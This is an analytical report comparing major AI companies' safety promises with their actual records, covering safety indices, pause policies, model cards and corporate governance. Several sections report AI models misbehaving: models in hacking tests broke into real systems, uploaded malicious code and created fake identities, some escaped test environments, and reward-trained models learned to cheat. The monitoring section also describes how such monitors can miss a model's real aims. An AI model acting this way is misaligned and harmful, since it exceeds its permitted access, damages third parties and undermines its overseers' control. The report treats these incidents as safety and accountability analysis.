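The institute's best defence is that it publishes the evidence its reviewers saw, so critics can grade the companies themselves. It also gives reviewers background on Chinese law so that they don't penalise Chinese companies simply for working under different rules. Partnership on AI, which has its roots in the industry, also found that a few companies disclose much more than the rest. In *AI experts major AI companies have significant safety gaps*, the Future of Life Institute's release about an earlier edition, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that such indices help hold companies to their commitments and encourage competitors to improve.

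Another problem is that answering the survey itself helps a company's score. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it lets a company supply evidence that it hasn't published elsewhere, as Meta and Google DeepMind did with details of their whistleblowing policies. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also scored highest, though careful companies may be more willing to answer. xAI had taken part in earlier editions but did not answer this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Reports of serious harm also counted against it, so not answering may explain little of the fall.

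The institute publishes the companies' answers in full. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether a company scored well because of what it did or because of how it described itself. The answers are still each company's own account, so the checking procedure requires outside evidence for them.

The transparency index gives a rough idea of how much taking part can help a company's score. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the average by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs' score by 19. Anthropic did not submit its own report but still scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all submitted one.

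### Why a ranking can be right when the grade is uncertain

A company's grade can depend on who is on the review panel even when its rank does not. Suppose a strict reviewer gives three companies a C, a D+ and a D-, while a lenient one gives them a B+, a B- and a C. Both reviewers rank the companies in the same order. The best company averages 2.43, a C+, with two strict reviewers and one lenient one, but 2.87, a B-, with two lenient reviewers and one strict one.

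The weights of the six domains have a similar effect. The table below shows scores recalculated from the published letter grades, first with equal weights and then with half the weight on one domain. The equal-weight scores are a little lower than the institute's, apparently because the institute rounds domain grades down to the nearest letter.

| Company | Equal weights | Half on existential safety | Half on information sharing | Half on current harms |
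|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 2.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.57 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.63 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 1.02 |

Anthropic always comes first, although its grade ranges from a C to a B-. The top three would stay in the same order under almost any weights, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Meta's fourth place is less secure, since it falls behind the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, if current harms count for half the grade. Only 0.01 separates Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so their published order isn't meaningful.

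Letter grades also make small differences look large. The institute appears to round overall scores down too, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. One passage of the index's report gives OpenAI a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades and leave only Mistral with an F.

The three scorecards also set very different standards. Anthropic earned 80% of the points for the White House commitments, 46% for transparency and 62% of the maximum in the AI Safety Index, so no single score can be taken as its true level of responsibility. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than Meta on all three, and xAI did much worse than any of them on the two that covered it. This agreement is some evidence for the ranking, but the scorecards rely on many of the same company documents, and two researchers worked on both the White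 House study and the transparency index.

Comparisons over time need the same caution. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) also ranked Anthropic first, with a C and 2.13 points. Its score has since risen by half a point, even though the 2026 reviewers said that it and other leading firms had retreated from earlier promises. Anthropic may have improved enough in other ways to make up for that. But the institute has also reduced the number of indicators from 42 to 37 and changed some of its reviewers, so part of the rise may come from changes to the index.

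## Promises compared with records at five firms

Anthropic ranked first on the AI Safety Index even though the reviewers thought it had retreated from earlier promises, so a company's rank is a poor guide to which promises it kept. Comparing each promise with what the company did and how it explained its actions is a better guide.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI that is smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

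*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start.

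OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the share. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20. It could have provided 5 units a year, or 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. At 5 units a year, the team should have received about 4 units by the time it closed. Tech Brew relays The New Yorker's report that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. That is at most half of what an even split required, unless the percentages refer to a later, larger total.

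OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. In a later letter to US senators, OpenAI said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The original wording partly supports this, since OpenAI made the promise to an effort rather than a named team. But that effort was to control superintelligence, and most safety work on current products has a different aim.

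OpenAI broke the pledge if it is read as a promise to the Superalignment effort. It could also be read as covering safety work in general, in which case it runs until July 2027 and can't be tested, because OpenAI has published no figures. Keeping it would now take only a small share of OpenAI's compute. At the end of 2024, OpenAI was running about 500,000 H100-equivalents on the higher estimate. Even if it had already secured all of them in 2023, the pledged fifth would be 100,000, or about 6% of what it had at the end of 2025.

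OpenAI kept a smaller promise from May 2024. Under its exit agreements, former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI would fix the paperwork, and it later reported that it had changed the documents and would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if the risk was still "critical" after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, it promised to halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards for that level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

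The promise became relevant that summer, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI found that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was delaying Astra's release. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that this pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold.

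The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. According to Fortune (2026), the tools must alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, so a model could continue for up to an hour after detection. The tools may also miss suspicious activity, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

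In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI reported a second pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Altman presented the August measures as a promise kept, though "partly kept" is fairer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were getting ahead of safety. OpenAI did stop valuable work, which is much better evidence than another policy document. But it was also rewriting the framework as its models approached the critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as critical for hacking. The 2025 wording would allow that release only if OpenAI had first specified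 safeguards for the critical level, and OpenAI itself decides whether safeguards are adequate.

### What Anthropic wrote about the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. Many people believe that Anthropic promised not to release the most capable models, and this passage is the nearest thing to such a promise in writing.

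That is a description and an aspiration, not a promise to stay behind competitors. At least two early investors left conversations with Amodei believing there was such a promise. Some employees later said it had only been a general strategy. There is no public record of the conversations, so any private promise cannot be tested.

The aspiration no longer describes the company. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 models set new industry benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic's Mythos model, from 2026, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic had already explained in the 2023 essay that it works at the frontier because many serious dangers may appear only in very capable models, and safety researchers need access to them. This reasoning supports building such models more strongly than it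 supports selling them.

Anthropic did keep a more specific promise from the same essay. It had said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company.

### Nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) organised the first version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. The main changes since then are below.

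| Version | Change to Anthropic's promises |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind; define ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models; manage finances so that a pause is possible |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test at least every six months instead of every three; Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival nears a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
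| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; new Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Anthropic states that it is still free to pause; a trust that helps choose its board can request outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public version |

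Anthropic kept several of these promises, including some that took a lot of work. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about weapons. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted to small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the interval between tests, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. By April 2026 it had also met two of its new public goals, although one was only to launch security research projects.

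Anthropic's record on promises about future levels is worse. It dropped the promise to define ASL-4 on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3. It said that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The original wording required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic broke the promise if it continued training such a model before 31 March, but withdrew it in time if it only did so afterwards. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the date is internal.

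Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the danger of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own if that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised at an earlier launch. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement.

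Version 3.0 also ended the general promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls this a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). "Implied" is too weak, because in 2023 Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" in bold type. In its statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic said that if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, it would not release that model or train more powerful ones until safeguards were in place. Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* opened with a similar commitment, although a footnote contained the exception for rivals. There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained a model when the old policy required a pause, so the verdict is "withdrawn".

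Anthropic has sometimes acted more cautiously than its written policy requires. It held Mythos back from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, then released a safer version to the public in June 2026. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. But the current policy sets no threshold for hacking, and no written promise required Anthropic to wait or will require it to do so next time.

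According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But when reporters later asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision. If the company doesn't know how a customer used its model, its promise about that use is very hard to check.

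### Claude's break-ins during tests

Anthropic's 2023 policy listed safeguards for ASL-3 models. The company said it would monitor internal use for attempts by AI systems to take unexpected real-world actions, respond promptly to alarms, and tell other laboratories about incidents.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The company's paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, says testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

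The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its hacking tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that they included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts depend on how many tests the institute ran on each model, so they don't show that Claude is more dangerous than OpenAI's models.

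Anthropic and OpenAI both partly blamed reinforcement learning, according to Fortune (2026). A model trained to earn a reward may learn to cheat or cause harm if doing so also earns the reward. Both companies built monitoring tools in response. Anthropic didn't pause. It said in August that it didn't need to if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published.

Anthropic kept its promise of openness, though this did some harm to its reputation. Its monitoring clearly failed to prevent the break-ins, but that doesn't prove it broke the 2023 promise, because later versions of the policy are much less specific about monitoring. Meta also reported that a model had escaped its test environment, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

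### Google's late model card

A model card is similar to a system card but shorter. In the White House commitments of July 2023, Google promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", including safety test results. Models were within scope if they were more powerful than the best models at the time.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model. Within a week it was offering the model free to Gemini app users, but it did not publish a model card until 16 April. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting the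 commitments.

Google's explanation is weak, because a warning that a product is experimental doesn't reduce the number of people who can misuse it. But the 2023 text set no deadline, and Google published the card before the model became generally available. The verdict is "partly kept". Other releases in 2025 show how much companies differed.

| Model | Released | Model card or system card | Delay |
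|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April | 5 April | None |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 22 May | None |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |

Prompt publication says nothing about quality. Meta was on time with Llama 4, but its card gave few results from tests for catastrophic risks.

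Google has done better on other promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Google's watermarking of AI-generated content, another of the White House commitments. Google has also extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and use of models inside the company. The reviewers still couldn't tell who at Google could stop a release without needing approval from its top executives.

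### Meta's and xAI's frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, all five firms promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February, about a week before the summit. Meta promised to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company couldn't reduce the risk. If the model would only make a catastrophe significantly easier to cause, Meta said it would not release the model.

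Two months later Meta released the weights of Llama 4. In the model card, Meta described its work on chemical, biological and other weapons, and concluded that the models would not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. It didn't publish enough results for anyone to check that conclusion against the thresholds, so although Meta kept its promise to publish a framework, outsiders can't tell whether it followed the framework. The question matters more for Llama than for a model that people can use only through an app, because users can remove Llama's safeguards and Meta can't take back downloaded weights.

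The 2026 index credits Meta for a more detailed framework and for paying outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. The reviewers were less impressed by its treatment of critics. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company was also enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging it.

xAI published only a draft by the Paris summit. It applied to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. That version came out on 20 August 2025, more than three months late, and xAI did not publicly explain the delay. In the meantime it had released Grok 4, its most capable model, with neither a final framework nor a model card. The promise to publish by Paris was partly kept, and the three-month promise was broken.

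The final framework includes numerical thresholds, which some competitors did not offer. For example, xAI would release a model only if fewer than half of its answers on the MASK test were dishonest. Grok 4 passed with 43% dishonest answers. This threshold is easy to check, but a seriously dishonest model could meet it. The Future of Life Institute also found no procedure that connected a failed test to a decision about release. If none exists, xAI could miss its own threshold and release the model anyway without breaking a promise.

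### The pause promises, before and after

In July 2026 the institute's reviewers accused four of the five firms of weakening or voiding promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The fifth, xAI, had made no comparable promise.

| Firm | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause whenever safeguards for the next level are not ready | 2026: delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safeguards that it doesn't yet match |
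| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing any model whose risk is still critical after safeguards | 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or take extra precautions, if a model nears a threshold before safeguards are ready | 2025: may follow its framework only if other developers adopt similar protections |
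| Meta | 2025: stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | 2026: weaker, according to the institute's reviewers |

Some of the earlier promises were weaker than they sounded. Google could always choose extra precautions instead of a pause. Meta's word "uniquely" meant that a dangerous model might not count if a competitor's model could do the same harm. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* notes that OpenAI promised to make any adjustment cautiously. OpenAI also said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment, so outsiders would at least know that it had used the exception.

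Anthropic's new conditions are harder to check. The first applies only if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Because several laboratories are close in capability, Anthropic could almost always say it lacked such evidence. The second condition requires strong evidence that all competitors at that level have made a convincing case for safety, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it.

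Meanwhile, within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause too. But they want one only if competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of them defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

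### The companies' case and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) has published the fullest defence of these changes. It says its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials end.

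Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it says this would have defeated the purpose.

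Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. They conclude that it is better to be honest about these limits than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow.

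Critics reply that a promise to pause is only useful if the company would otherwise prefer to continue, so it offers no assurance if the company can change it when that moment comes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from laboratories worthless. Williams and Freund, who were rather negative at first, still point out that a pause would warn governments much more strongly than a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

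The argument about ambiguity is the less convincing part of the defence. An unclear test is a reason to write a better one, or to treat a doubtful result as positive. Anthropic took the second approach when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that it needed them. It could have promised to do the same at higher levels.

The argument about competitors is better, but its strength depends on who is ahead. A company that leads by four months can pause for that long before anyone else has the dangerous capability. If it is behind, a pause achieves little except as an example to others. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead follows this logic. Yet Anthropic gave up its general promise because of a forecast that careless competitors would move ahead while it paused. The company concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation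 "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI's pauses in August and September are some evidence against the forecast, because the company stopped important work twice without waiting for anyone else. Each pause lasted only about two weeks, though, and solving a hard safety problem could take a year.

Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, and the company must publish the change by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. A safety promise that a board can change overnight gives the public less security than it seems to, as a compute contract with a short notice period does for its buyer.

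Anthropic deserves credit for listing its changes in a public log, since people can only criticise a withdrawal they know about. It also kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise. But Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest promises it could have made without waiting for competitors, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should also campaign harder for regulation.

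### Which promises last

| Kind of promise | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Safety frameworks, model cards, Risk Reports | Kept, but sometimes late or with little detail |
| Put a specified safeguard in place | ASL-3, Google's watermarks | Kept |
| Stop at a future threshold | The four firms' pause promises, ASL-4 | Revised before or as the threshold approaches |
| Provide a share of resources | OpenAI's 20% | Broken or untestable |
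| Act depending on what competitors do | Anthropic's and Google's current conditions | Untestable |

These are famous cases, so the proportion of broken promises means little. The differences between kinds of promise are more informative because they recur at companies with very different reputations. Anthropic and OpenAI both reconsidered a threshold as their models approached it. OpenAI, Google and xAI, which ranked second, third and seventh on the index, all published model cards late.

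Companies mostly keep promises when they can roughly estimate the cost of keeping them. In 2023 Anthropic could estimate this for blocking questions about weapons, but nobody could for a pause of unknown length at an unknown date.

Publishing a safety framework is also becoming weaker evidence of good intentions, because California, New York and the European Union have started to require it of frontier developers. A company that publishes one from now on may simply be obeying the law. Conduct that no law or written promise required, such as Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, is better evidence.

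Better wording could make some of the untestable promises checkable. OpenAI could have promised a fixed number of GPU-hours each quarter to a named research programme and had an auditor confirm that the programme received them. A company could also promise that any weakening of its safety framework will take effect only after six months and will not apply to models already in training. It could still decide to weaken the framework, but it could no longer do so two weeks after announcing that a model was close to the threshold.

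## How integration changes the cost of keeping safety promises

A promise to pause is hard to keep partly because nobody knows in advance what the pause will cost. Vertical integration can raise that cost, because a firm with long-term commitments to chips and buildings must pay for them even while they are idle. But it can also lower the cost, since a firm that controls its machines, models and products may notice trouble sooner and stop only the work that causes it.

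### What 12 idle days would cost

OpenAI's second pause of 2026 lasted 12 days. OpenAI hasn't published the cost, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough estimate for a similar laboratory. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $61.5 million a day. If all its machines had stood idle for 12 days, it would have paid about $740 million for unused compute.

A real pause stops much less than all of a firm's computing. The firm still has to serve customers, which accounted for up to 27% of Anthropic's compute bill. OpenAI's September pause covered only the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The last two rows of the table below assume that this training and evaluation takes 40% of research compute, which is a guess.

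| What stops for 12 days | Cost of the idle compute |
|---|---|
| Everything | $740 million |
| All research, while serving continues | $540 million |
| Only work on the most capable models | $215 million |
| The same, but half of those chips move to other work | $108 million |

The laboratory owes most of this money whether or not it pauses, so its real loss is the work the machines would have done. A laboratory that rented its research machines by the hour could hand them back and save the $540 million, but long commitments remove that option. The commitments matter less during a shortage, because the laboratory can use the freed chips to serve customers. Anthropic was renting extra machines at high prices in the summer of 2026, so it would have had plenty of uses for freed chips.

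Delayed or lost sales could cost a firm more than idle chips during a pause. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, or about 0.4% a day. If a 12-day pause set all of that growth back by 12 days, revenue would be about 5% lower than otherwise, or roughly $800 million a quarter. This estimate is pessimistic because sales of existing models would keep growing during a pause, but a late model can also lose customers to a competitor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, soon had about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with 8% for Claude Fable.

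Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises boards to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Stopping all of Anthropic's research for that long would idle about $4 billion of compute at the second quarter's spending rate, or $7 billion at the third quarter's. The company could pay that from its $146.6 billion reserve. Losing 90 days of growth would be harder to absorb, because revenue would be almost a third lower on the same pessimistic assumption.

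Delay is also becoming more expensive. Anthropic's signed contracts for the 12 months from October 2026 come to about $194 million a day, more than three times its daily spending on compute in the second quarter.

### Whether control makes it easier to stop

OpenAI rented nearly all of its compute and still stopped its training twice. To halt a training run, a laboratory needs to control the software that runs it, which it can do on rented hardware. Owning hardware doesn't seem to make firms more careful. Of the five American firms on the AI Safety Index, Anthropic got the best grade and owns very little hardware, while xAI, which owned most of its hardware, got an F. OpenAI, which rents, got the same C as Google DeepMind, which uses its parent's data centres. Five firms are too few to establish a pattern, but their grades don't support the idea that a responsible laboratory must own its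 data centres.

Control of distribution makes more difference to how easily a laboratory can keep its safety promises. A laboratory that serves a model through its own app or API can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. It learns much less about customers who buy through another company's cloud, and it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI cited the need for such control as one reason for its decision to cut off Cursor, which it has since reversed.

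Revenue from products can also pay for safety work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the research has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. Funding is fairly dependable for research that has both, but less so for research that has no commercial use or that might show the company should slow down. OpenAI's Superalignment team mostly lost when it competed with the rest of the company for GPUs.

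In the clearest case of a laboratory accepting a delay for security, the security work also protected its commercial interests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining a new model while it strengthened its protection against theft of the weights. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but the weights are also the company's most valuable property. A similar delay to address a risk that threatened only the public would be stronger evidence that the company prioritizes safety.

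### Who can say no at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This check is well chosen, because a company under pressure from competitors is especially likely to use that argument.

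The prospectus describes the trust's members as "financially disinterested trustees", so they shouldn't gain from an early release. The trust holds a single Class T share, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

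The trust can also fall short of the board majority it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the trust was entitled to four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Amodei would have decided.

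Most other shareholder votes depend on one Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes. Buyers of the public Class A shares therefore can't outvote founders who agree. But if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A safety dispute that divided the founders could give public investors the decisive vote on any question that went to shareholders. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

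Few outsiders can make Anthropic follow the trust agreement. Sharma explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and until the case ends. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, so a tenth of the company would cost about $140 billion at the offer price of $83. Voting shares are only part of the total, so the required stake could cost less, but no venture capital firm seems to own more than 5% of the company, according to Garfinkle.

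As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its mission against other interests, which lets its directors be careful but doesn't oblige them to put safety first. The prospectus warns that this duty may conflict with the company's financial performance and lower the value of Class A shares, and that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors. Those warnings make it harder for investors to complain later about a cautious decision. But Delaware law allows only stockholders to sue over the balancing duty, so a member of the public harmed by a reckless release couldn't sue on that basis.

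Investors can still apply pressure without winning votes. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' pay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock over its public benefit duty. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, but the targets are redacted in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell whether delaying one model would put that money at risk. Even Anthropic's charitable fund has an interest in growth. It starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline.

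### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's structure gives safety stronger formal protection than Anthropic's. Under its October 2025 reorganisation, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, whereas Anthropic's directors must also weigh stockholders' financial interests. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, and the foundation had a large financial interest of its own because it owned about a quarter of the company.

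OpenAI's earlier structure failed in November 2023, when the non-profit's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't keep him out. Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and hadn't ordered a halt to any model, so the dispute wasn't simply between safety and money. But it showed that a board can lose to a commercial partner with enough compute and cash to take on the whole staff. Anthropic's trustees could face something similar, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models.

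Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the shareholder votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. They could order a long pause at their companies' AI laboratories and pay for it from advertising profits without asking a lender or another shareholder. They could also overrule a laboratory that wanted to wait, and neither company has an outside body that could insist on a delay. DeepMind spent years seeking more independence from Google, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

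### Why laboratories want to slow down together

According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus shows that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier development unilaterally. On his reading, its core plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. This plan may soon conflict with its safety policy. Rijo reports that the November amendment warned that the company might "imminently" reach the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The progress its business depends on is therefore also a reason for more caution under the policy.

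Suppose two laboratories are each considering a three-month pause. A laboratory that pauses alone loses $5 billion in profit to the other. Each laboratory values the reduced danger at $1.5 billion per laboratory that pauses. The table shows what one laboratory gains or loses, depending on the cost of its idle machines.

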